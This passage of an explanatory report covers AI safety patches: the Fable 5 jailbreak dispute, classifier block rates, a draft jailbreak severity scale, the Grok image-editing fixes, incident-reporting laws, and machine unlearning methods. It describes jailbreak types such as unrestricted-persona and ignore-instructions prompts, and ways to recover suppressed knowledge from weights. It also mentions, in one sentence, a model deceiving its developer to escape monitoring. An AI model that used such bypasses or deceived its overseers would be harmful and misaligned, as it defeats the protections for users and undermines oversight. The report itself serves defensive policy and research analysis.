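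That assessment comes from the company with the most to lose from the suspension, and the government did not publish a competing one. An independent laboratory could have narrowed the disagreement quickly by running the technique on Fable 5 and on weaker models. CNAS recommends a standing process for such testing, run by the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The two agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, try it on other companies' models, rate the danger and decide what to make public.

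### What the new classifier achieved

Anthropic responded by training a new safety classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. When it blocks a request, the user is notified and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic does not mention any change to the model's weights, so the underlying abilities presumably remained.

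Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified this number, but Anthropic says only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

A block rate of 99% is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

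$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Real attempts are not independent, and a provider can notice an account that repeatedly sets off the classifier. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. But the figure applies to one technique and gives little indication of how the classifier will handle the next one.

The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the rate, but even a tiny one matters because almost all requests are harmless. Suppose that one coding request in 100,000 is malicious, and that a new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of the others. It will then block about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one it has a chance to catch. This may be justified, since a wrongly blocked programmer gets a slightly worse answer, while a successful attack could shut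 down a hospital. But if a provider adds such a classifier after every report, many legitimate users will be unable to rely on the model.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic attributed part of the trouble in June to the lack of any agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, on the model of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. The draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return covers only cyberattacks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

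- *Capability gain* measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused. A score of zero ends the assessment and makes the finding CJS-0.
- *Breadth* measures how many targets and types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
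- *Ease of weaponization* measures how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

Assessors can raise the resulting level but can't lower it. They can raise it, for example, if no fix will be available soon or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another open finding.

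Suppose a researcher privately tells the hypothetical provider about a jailbreak that makes its model write working attacks on office printers. Capability gain is high because other public models fail at this task and specialists say the jailbreak would save them days of work. Breadth is low because the attacks work on printers from several manufacturers but on nothing else. Ease of weaponization is low because the jailbreak takes skilled prompting and about twenty attempts. Discoverability is zero because only the researcher and the provider know the technique. The finding calls for a quick fix but probably not a shutdown.

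A week later someone posts the technique on a public forum. Discoverability rises from zero to the full score, which raises the total even though the model hasn't changed. A year later, other companies' models can write the same attacks for anyone who asks, so capability gain falls to zero and the finding drops to CJS-0. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that exposed the flaw just before then would have been severe, but one that exposes it today gives an attacker nothing, because every scanner detects it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the draft's other examples include a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which rates CJS-4.

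Going by Anthropic's test results, the Amazon report would score at or near zero for capability gain, so the scale would put the incident that took Fable 5 offline at or near the bottom. That is a reason to want a shared scale, but also to be wary of this one, since Anthropic drafted it during the dispute. The moving baseline is also a drawback, because if every developer's models become more dangerous together, the same help from any one of them scores lower each year even as more people can get it.

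Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, objects that the criteria ignore where the model is deployed. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is a smaller problem than a jailbroken agent that can operate a company's production systems. The newsletter also argues that an independent body should own the scale, because people would not trust software vendors to grade their own flaws. The alternative scale from CNAS covers many of the same factors, but also includes whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or keeps working through a long conversation or hours of autonomous work. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by November the industry's Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system.

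Developers can't yet tell whether the government would accept any of these ratings. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities in August but decided not to release it publicly.

### Narrowing a safeguard again

An emergency safeguard is often too broad because its designers have little time to learn which requests it should block. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests indicated that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. A user who asked about a blood test could get an answer from a less capable model instead.

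On 7 August Anthropic replaced this classifier with a narrower one. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company consulted internal and external experts and rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, describing harmless uses in detail. It used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and professional research that could be used for either good or harm. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The announcement gives no figure for the dangerous requests that the narrower classifier misses, and a regulator would need both numbers to judge the change.

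Anthropic later narrowed the cybersecurity safeguards as well. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. Some of this reduction came from greater precision, and some from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Much of what the Amazon researchers had got the earlier model to do in June was now allowed.

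The requirement that each patch preserve the effect of earlier ones is harder to apply when a provider deliberately loosens a safeguard. A test written in June to confirm that the model refuses to find vulnerabilities should fail on Fable 5.1, because Anthropic has since decided to allow that work. After many revisions, a provider needs to know which failed tests show that a safeguard broke by accident and which reflect a deliberate change.

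### Successive fixes to Grok's image editing

In January 2026, regulators in several countries had to judge a series of fixes to Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, while it stayed online in most places. Grok has an account on the social network X, which was under the same ownership. Around the turn of the year, users discovered that they could reply to a photograph of a real person, in some cases a child, and have Grok post a version with the clothes removed or replaced by a bikini.

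Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. On 9 January, X limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make the images, but anyone who paid still could. A European Commission spokesman responded that the Commission did not want to see such images, with or without a subscription.

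Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. The Malaysian regulator said that X, in its replies to the regulator's notices, relied mainly on users to report images and did not address the risks in the tool's design. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

X announced a more substantial fix on 14 January. It said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users including subscribers, and would block users from generating such pictures in countries where they were illegal. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its investigation open to establish what had gone wrong. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after concluding that X had added sufficient safeguards, and Indonesia followed on 1 February on condition that it could keep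 monitoring the service.

Malaysia and Indonesia wanted to know whether the service was safe enough to restore, so a good enough patch could satisfy them. The European Commission, which opened proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, asked whether X had assessed the risks before it added Grok's functions to the network. If X had not, a later patch could not make up for it. The patch was also incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested Grok in the second half of January, its public account had largely stopped producing such images, but the chatbot still made sexualised versions of their photographs, even when they told it that the person had not consented.

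### Duties to report incidents

In the EU and California, the law sets deadlines for telling the authorities about the worst incidents. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical care, must report to the national authority where the incident happened. (In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems.)

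Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can order them to restrict or recall a model. The Act requires these reports "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it, including updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

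California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or from loss of control of a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

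| Rule | Event | Latest time for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Any other serious incident | 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
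| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |

The European periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident or of its model's part in it, and the Californian periods start when the company discovers the incident.

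The Fable 5 bypass would probably not have triggered any of these duties, because researchers found it and nobody reported any harm. The Grok images are more likely to qualify under European law, which counts breaches of fundamental-rights protections, than under SB 53, which focuses on deaths and catastrophes. The reporting laws therefore miss many of the hazards that call for urgent patches, though voluntary promises cover some of those. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them.

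The AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to take corrective action when it investigates a serious incident. However, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who replaces a faulty classifier within the hour may stop the harm but also destroy evidence of what caused it, unless the provider has kept a copy of the version that failed.

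## Ways to carry out a request, from filters to retraining

A provider can add a filter within the hour, while retraining a large model takes months. In general, the quicker a method is, the more of the disputed material it leaves in the weights. Suppose Anna Berg asks a provider to stop its chatbot from giving out her home address, which the model learned in training. The provider could use a filter, further training, a direct edit to the weights, or partial or full retraining. It could also leave her address out of the next model.

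### Filters built from past requests

A filter on Anna Berg's name would also stop harmless answers, as ChatGPT's block on "David Mayer" did. In *CURaTE*, Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) propose a filter that compares the meaning of each question with stored deletion requests. It uses an embedding model, a small neural network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.

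Before deployment, Bae and colleagues train the embedding model on ordinary questions, each with a paraphrase and a near miss that uses similar words to ask something else. Training moves each question closer to its paraphrase and further from its near miss. "What is Anna Berg's address?" should end up close to "Where does Anna Berg live?" and further from "Where does Anna Berg work?" This training needs no data from deletion requests, so the provider does it only once.

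When a request arrives, the provider stores its embedding $f_i$. For each user's question, with embedding $p$, the filter finds the most similar stored request:

$$s_{\max} = \max_i \frac{p \cdot f_i}{\|p\|\,\|f_i\|}$$

This score is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it falls as the meanings diverge. If $s_{\max}$ reaches a chosen threshold, the service returns a stock refusal such as "I don't know". Otherwise the model answers normally.

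Adding a batch of requests took 0.04 seconds in Bae and colleagues' tests, compared with 3 to 5.5 minutes for methods that trained the model or an adapter. The filter added about 0.01 seconds to each query. The team also used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Researchers teach a model details about these authors, then try to remove them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the service's answers and the true ones fell from 0.51 to 0.04 for the authors it was supposed to forget, and only from 0.97 to 0.96 for the others.

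Across four benchmarks, the filter caught 93% of the questions it should have refused, but about 10% of its refusals were wrong. A lower threshold would catch more questions about Anna Berg's address but also refuse more harmless ones. Bae and colleagues saw no decline over ten batches, but they acknowledge that a real service might receive thousands or millions of requests. They also acknowledge that they have not fully tested deliberate attempts to get round the filter.

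*ICCU* describes a filter that accumulates written rules. For each batch of requests, it groups the examples by meaning and has a language model write one refusal rule per group. One rule covers questions asking for detailed instructions on making hazardous chemical or biological agents. The provider keeps each rule and its group's average embedding, and discards the examples. The system then measures how far each new question is from the nearest groups. If the question is far from all of them, the model answers at once. Otherwise, a language model reads the relevant rules and decides whether any of them applies.

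ICCU refused 93–97% of the hazardous questions in WMDP and about 3% of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Without the distance check, the language model saw rules alongside every question and refused 27% of MMLU. The rules also worked across languages. On TOFU questions translated into Russian, ICCU refused about 95% of those it should have, while a classifier trained on English examples refused 11%. Two well-known jailbreaks, which tell the model to adopt an unrestricted persona or to ignore its instructions, made little difference, but this is weak evidence of how ICCU would handle a new attack designed specifically against it.

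A provider can undo either filter by deleting the stored entry, and neither harms the model's abilities because neither changes the weights. But this means Anna Berg's address remains in the weights. The provider must also keep a list of what to hide, and a readable rule that names her is itself personal data. The filter works only on the provider's own service, so if the provider publishes the weights or someone steals them, anyone can run the model without it.

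### Training a model to forget

Approximate unlearning fine-tunes the model on a forget set, which here might contain twenty differently worded questions about where Anna Berg lives, each with its correct answer. Most methods also need a retain set of material the model should still know.

Gradient ascent is the simplest version. Ordinary training makes the correct answer more likely, and gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set $D_f$ by minimizing

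$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. The trouble is that the logarithm has no lower limit. Reducing the probability of the address from one in a million to one in a hundred million lowers the loss as much as reducing it from 50% to 0.5%. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the address has stopped appearing, and the model's other abilities suffer. Ren and colleagues point out that the method also treats every token alike, so it penalizes common phrases such as "lives at" along with the street name.

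Engineers can limit the damage by adding a term for the retain set, which makes the total loss $L = L_f + \lambda L_r$. Here $L_f$ is the forgetting loss, and $L_r$ is either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a measure of how much the model's predictions on it have changed. $\lambda$ sets how much weight the retain set gets.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forgetting loss itself so that it weakens as the model forgets. Let $r$ be the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability before unlearning. NPO minimizes

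$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)\right],$$

where $\beta$ is a positive setting. Each example's push on the weights is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ times as strong as under gradient ascent. At the start $r = 1$ and the two methods push equally hard. With $\beta = 1$, once the address is a hundred times less likely than before, NPO pushes only about 2% as hard.

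Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at a chosen layer when the model reads text $x$, and $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the activations before unlearning. RMU picks a random direction $u$ and a size $c$, and minimizes

$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\right\|^2.$$

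When the model processes text like the forget set, its activations move towards the same meaningless vector $c\,u$, so the later layers receive little useful information. The term weighted by $\alpha$ keeps activations on the retain set $D_r$ near their original values. Because RMU needs only text on a subject, not the exact answers to suppress, it is better suited to removing knowledge of broad hazards than a single fact such as an address.

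In Bae and colleagues' tests on TOFU, one round of gradient ascent reduced the similarity score from 0.50 to 0.39 for the forgotten authors and from 0.97 to 0.72 for the others. NPO did much better, with 0.07 for the forgotten authors and 0.87 for the others, partly because their version also used a retain set.

Hazardous knowledge overlaps more with what a model should keep. *ICCU* reports results for a 14-billion-weight model after it unlearned three hazardous subjects one after another. Gradient ascent cut its score on WMDP's biology questions from 80% to 26%, about chance, but also cut its general-knowledge score from 75% to 24%. With RMU, the scores fell less, to 46% on biology and 60% on general knowledge. A low hazard score may therefore mean only that the model has lost its ability to answer questions in general.

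These rounds took a few minutes on small models, not counting the time spent finding good settings. A commercial model would take longer, and the provider would have to test the result before releasing it.

### Editing a single fact

Model editing changes one association by calculating a change to selected weights, without retraining the model on many examples. A common approach, which goes back to 2022 work by Meng, Bau and colleagues, treats a weight matrix in one of the model's middle layers as a kind of lookup table. When the model reads a person's name, that layer multiplies a vector $k_*$, the key, by the matrix $W$ to produce another vector, the value. The value carries information about the person to later layers.

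To change what the model answers about Anna Berg's address, an engineer first searches for a new value $v_*$ that makes the model say it doesn't know. The simplest edit that produces this value is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,k_*^\top}{k_*^\top k_*}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives $v_*$, as intended. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $(v_* - Wk_*)$ times the overlap $k_*^\top k / k_*^\top k_*$. A key at right angles to Anna Berg's has zero overlap, so its output stays the same. If the key for a different Anna Berg has an overlap of 0.2, its output shifts by a fifth of the full change, which may be enough to corrupt an answer about her. Practical methods reduce this spillover by measuring which keys are common in ordinary text and adjusting the edit to change their outputs less.

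The edit applies to a question that begins with her name. Asking who lives at that address gives the layer a different key, so the model may still produce her name. The method also assumes that engineers can find where the model stores a fact, which is doubtful because memorization spreads widely through the weights. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which changing randomly chosen regions of a model worked as well for unlearning as changing regions that researchers had linked to the data.

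UniErase, one of the methods that Bae and colleagues tested, combines editing with refusal. It adds a special token to the model's vocabulary and trains the model to refuse whenever that token appears. It then edits the weights so that the model produces the token first when given a question from the forget set. On TOFU's first batch, this reduced the score for forgotten authors to 0.05 and kept the score for the others at 0.95. In a separate timing test, it took more than five minutes a batch. But UniErase works only on facts in the form of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Anna Berg, lives at, 12 Mill Lane", and on a benchmark about real people it failed to suppress enough of the target information.

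Task arithmetic is a broader kind of editing. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight changes from the original model. According to Ren and colleagues, attackers recovered even more from models edited this way than from models treated with gradient ascent.

### Retraining all or part of the model

Researchers judge every other method by comparing it with retraining. If Anna Berg's address appears on one web page, the provider removes that page from the training collection and trains a new model from scratch. Nothing from the page can survive in the new weights, though the model may still learn the address from another page the provider missed. For the hypothetical provider, retraining would cost 100 million dollars and take three months.

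SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training reduces the computation needed for retraining by splitting the training data into shards and training a separate model on each. The service combines the models' predictions to answer a question. When someone asks for deletion, the provider retrains only the model whose shard contained the data. According to Liu, this takes $1/N$ of the computation of full retraining for $N$ shards, or less if the provider can restart from a checkpoint saved before training reached that data.

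With 20 shards, the hypothetical provider could satisfy one request for 5 million dollars in under five days. However, it receives 40 requests a month. If each concerns one document in a random shard, the expected number of shards it must retrain is

$$20\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^{40}\right) \approx 17.4,$$

at a cost of about 87 million dollars, which is nearly as much as retraining everything. With 1,000 shards, the same batch would affect about 39 of them and cost only 3.9 million. But each model would learn from a thousandth of the data, and the provider would have to maintain a thousand models.

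Splitting the data more finely reduces the accuracy of small models only slightly. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports that going from 5 to 200 shards on forest-cover data cut the time to retrain a shard from 3.4 seconds to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.6%. Large language models would probably lose more, because their abilities depend on training one large model on a great deal of text. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes such schemes as rarely practical for these models because they require specialised training systems and much more storage. A provider also cannot apply SISA to a model it has already trained, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025).

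Splitting is more promising for adapters. A provider could train a separate adapter on each customer's documents, then retrain or delete it without changing the others. The removal would be exact for everything that adapter had learned. This would not help Anna Berg, because her address is in the main weights.

Differentially private training makes deletion less necessary. Engineers limit how far any one example can move the weights and add random noise, so that the finished model would have been almost the same without that example. The noise tends to reduce accuracy. Liu notes that the guarantee also weakens with the number of deletion requests, at best in proportion to its square root, so 480 requests would weaken it about 22-fold.

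Exact methods are attractive for legal claims because the procedure guarantees the result. The provider only has to show that it trained the new weights without the page, not that every possible question fails to reveal the address. But an outsider can't confirm this from the weights alone, because two different datasets can produce the same model. The proof therefore depends on trustworthy records of training, which might also let the provider replay part of a run instead of repeating all of it.

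### Leaving material out of the next model

Many companies answer deletion requests by excluding the data from future training. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used the same approach to limit the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the weights, so it could not rely on filters or recall the model later.

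According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed the model getting better at hacking as it trained on more general material. It traced the improvement to security content in the data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both but kept general programming tasks. It then tested whether the model could write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each.

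A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of these tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, presumably because attacking software takes many of the same skills as understanding and writing it. Excluding data works best for specific items, such as a page with Anna Berg's address, and less well for abilities that a model can learn from harmless material.

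According to Moonshot's Kimi blog, K3.1 Pro is K3 with substantially more training, so the cuts could not remove anything K3 had already learned. Anna Berg's address would also remain in a new model built this way.

### Why suppressed material can return

Approximate unlearning changes the weights that hold the disputed material, but experiments suggest that it often builds something like a filter inside the model rather than removing the material. Ren and colleagues discuss tests in which researchers compared a model's activations on questions they had made it forget, questions they wanted it to keep, and questions it had never seen. A model that had really forgotten would treat the forgotten and never-seen questions alike. After unlearning, however, the never-seen questions stayed close to the retained ones, while the forgotten questions formed a separate cluster, so the model could still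 recognise them. When researchers put a forgotten question next to an ordinary one, the model failed to answer the ordinary one too.

Suppressed material can return when someone trains the model further. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, measured this on the TOFU benchmark with a three-billion-weight model. They retrained unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set and tested them on the rest, reporting the highest score across several training settings. For the model unlearned with RMU, the similarity of its answers to the true ones rose from 14 to 88 on a 100-point scale. The score rose from 19 to 45 for gradient ascent with a retain set and stayed at about 18 for NPO.

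Training on unrelated material can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues also made models forget facts about real people until they scored zero on a multiple-choice test, then trained them on 1,000 general instructions that didn't mention those facts. In one model with three billion weights, this training raised the score to 33% when the facts had been removed by gradient ascent with a retain set, 14% when they had been removed by RMU, and 8% when they had been removed by NPO. The score rose least after NPO, but NPO had done the most damage, reducing the model's score on facts it should have kept from 89% to 56%.

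A recovered answer doesn't always prove that the model had kept it, because retraining can teach a model new facts and some attacks can make it produce text it has never seen. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore recommends giving the same training to a reference model that never saw the disputed data, and counting only the difference in how fast the two recover. Li and colleagues' tests have no such reference model, but they score only questions that weren't used in the retraining. The jump to 88 on those questions is hard to explain unless most of the answers were still in the weights.

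Quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer digits, can also undo unlearning. Providers often use it because the model then needs less memory and costs less to run. Suppose rounding keeps one decimal place and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so the change disappears. *QUAIL* (2026) shows that if this happens to most weights, the rounded model behaves much like the original and can reproduce the forgotten text.

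The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that quantization recovered little on its own but more when combined with other techniques. *KUDA* (2026) and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) each present an unlearning method whose effects persisted after 4-bit quantization. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a different problem. Models that had undergone gradient ascent or NPO without a retain set lost much of their general ability after quantization.

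These results suggest that larger changes to the weights are harder to reverse but do more damage to the model's other abilities. In the study of private information, too, the settings that best resisted recovery tended to weaken the model overall. Unlearning methods that account for later training can improve this trade-off. Li and colleagues simulated such training during unlearning, which reduced RMU's score after retraining from 88 to 52, though that is still a substantial recovery.

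How much this matters depends on who has the weights. Users of a hosted chatbot can't round its weights, and they can retrain the model only if the provider offers fine-tuning. But the provider routinely does both, and either could unintentionally bring back Anna Berg's address, so testing has to cover the version that users receive. If anyone can download the weights, the developer has to assume that somebody will try to recover what it suppressed.

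### Matching methods to demands

Suppressing outputs can be enough when a demand concerns only what users receive, but the EDPB and the Munich court also consider what someone could extract from the weights. A patch cannot satisfy an order to delete a whole model, like the one against Everalbum.

| Method | Delay | Stop the service revealing data or copying text | Remove data or a copy from the weights | Reduce a newly found hazard |
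|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Seconds to hours | Yes, except for questions it misses | No | Yes, on the provider's own service |
| Approximate unlearning | Minutes in small experiments, plus testing | Usually | Only if extraction tests fail, and later changes may undo it | Partly, with a risk to related abilities |
| Model editing | Minutes in small experiments, plus testing | For single facts, in the wordings tested | Doubtful | Poorly suited to broad hazards |
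| SISA | Days per shard, if planned before training | Yes, for documents the provider can find | Yes, for those documents | Only if the provider can identify the harmful documents |
| Full retraining | Months | Yes, for documents the provider can find | Yes, for those documents | Too slow for an emergency |
| Exclusion from the next model | Until the next release | Not in the current model | Only in a new model trained from scratch | Partly, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro |

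## What happens to a model's abilities when patches accumulate

Approximate unlearning and model editing are the quick ways to change a model's main weights, so a provider that relies on them will alter the same weights again and again. Suppose that each request costs the model 3% of its remaining utility, meaning how well it does its ordinary tasks. After 20 requests it keeps

$$0.97^{20} \approx 54\%$$

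of its original utility. But this calculation, like the earlier one for losses of half a percent per patch, assumes that every patch costs the same share, whatever came before it. In experiments, the cost of a patch has risen, held steady or fallen to almost nothing over a sequence, and some models have regained abilities that earlier patches damaged.

### Three hundred unlearning requests

*FIT to Forget* describes an unusually long unlearning test, with up to 300 requests in a row. The researchers used GPT-4o to write 600 short texts containing invented personal information, imitation copyrighted works and harmful content such as rumours. They trained several models on these texts, then made the models unlearn some of the texts, one request at a time. They trained a reference model on only the texts that the other models were meant to keep. The "retain utility" score is 1 when a patched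 model matches the reference model on those texts and 0 when it is far off.

One round of gradient ascent did Llama 3 8B little harm. Over a sequence, however, its accuracy dropped sharply within 25 requests, both on the texts it should forget and on those it should keep. Other methods produced very different curves on the same model:

| Method | Retain utility after 60 requests | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 | General knowledge (MMLU) after 300 |
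|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 62% |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 58% |
| NPO with a retain set | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 61% |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 66% |

The reference model scored 66% on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%. Gradient ascent with a retain set nearly destroyed the model and then restored about half of its retain utility, presumably because every later patch also trained it on the retain set. The size of the loss also depends on the test. After 300 rounds of NPO, the model lost about an eighth of its MMLU score but over nine-tenths of its retain utility.

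With FIT, the paper's own method, most of the decline in the model's abilities came in the first 120 requests, and then it levelled off. FIT skips passages that repeat earlier requests, unless leaving them out would noticeably change the model's loss. It uses a gentler unlearning method for requests to which the model is very sensitive, and it changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most to each request. Choosing the unlearning method to suit each request mattered most. When the researchers fixed that choice in advance, retain utility ended at 0.07 and the score on grade-school maths problems fell to 14%, compared with 57% for the full version.

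Skipping repeated passages helped less in these tests, but it addresses a problem any provider would have. If forty people ask to have their addresses removed, their requests will all contain phrases such as "lives at". If each patch made that phrase 10% less likely, forty patches would reduce its probability to 1.5% of the original, even though nobody had asked for its removal.

### Why later requests can cost more

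Similar unlearning requests also damage a model's other abilities. An early patch partly erases material that a later request covers, so when the provider applies the usual treatment for the later request, it removes too much. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this cascading degradation.

They tested this by making a model unlearn five groups of TOFU's fictional authors in turn, using NPO with a retain set. Before they reached each later group, the model already gave the correct answers about it a much lower probability than at the start. They then unlearned each group separately from the original model, adjusting the training so that the model forgot roughly as much as it had in the sequence. The steps in the sequence reduced utility more than the separate ones did, and the reductions grew as the sequence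 went on.

Their results for the small model Phi-1.5 show that the percentage of utility lost with each patch can vary widely. Over five patches, the model's utility score fell from 0.524 to 0.482, 0.447, 0.381, 0.309 and finally 0.184, so the patches removed 8%, 7%, 15%, 19% and 40% of the remaining utility. The model kept 35% of its original utility, but would have kept 66% if every patch had removed the same percentage as the first.

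Wuerkaixi and colleagues also prove that the effect occurs in a simple classifier with two possible answers. During unlearning by gradient ascent, each example changes the classifier's weights in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. For an untouched example with $p = 0.99$, this factor is 0.01. If an earlier patch has already lowered $p$ to 0.5, the change is 50 times as large, even though there is less left to forget.

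Negative preference optimization (NPO) is meant to prevent this damage by training less strongly against an answer as the model's probability of giving it falls below a reference level. But if the provider resets that reference level with every patch, NPO trains at full strength again on answers the model has already half forgotten.

### Three ways to keep patches apart

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, leave the main weights alone. Their system, O3, puts all deletions into one shared adapter, which learns to give answers such as "I don't know". To stop a new request from disturbing earlier ones, training adds the penalty

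$$\lambda\,\|A_{t-1}^\top A_t\|^2,$$

where the columns of $A_t$ are the directions in which the adapter can move a layer's output after request $t$. The penalty is zero if they are all at right angles to the previous version's directions. A separate detector for each request judges how closely a user's question resembles the deleted material, and the service applies the adapter more strongly the closer the match. This protects ordinary answers without any retain set, but the deleted material stays in the main weights, as it does behind a filter.

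ALKN, proposed by Wuerkaixi and colleagues, does change the main weights. It is a form of task arithmetic, which subtracts weight changes, but ALKN alters only some of the weights for each request. It favours weights that earlier requests did not change, and those where the change would also suit the retain set. It slows training on weights that earlier requests changed, and sets easier training targets for half-forgotten material. After five requests, Phi-1.5 still scored 0.453. Wuerkaixi and colleagues report that ALKN keeps over 95% of a model's utility, but 0.453 is about 86% of 0.524.

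Belieni and colleagues object that patches can interfere even when they change different weights, because every input passes through the whole network. Consider a layer with two weights, $w = (w_1, w_2)$, whose output for an input $x$ is $w \cdot x$. The first request concerned the input $a = (0.8, 0.6)$, and its patch changed only $w_1$. The second concerns $b = (0, 1)$, and its patch lowers only $w_2$, by 1. The output for $b$ falls by 1, as intended, but the output for $a$ also falls by 0.6.

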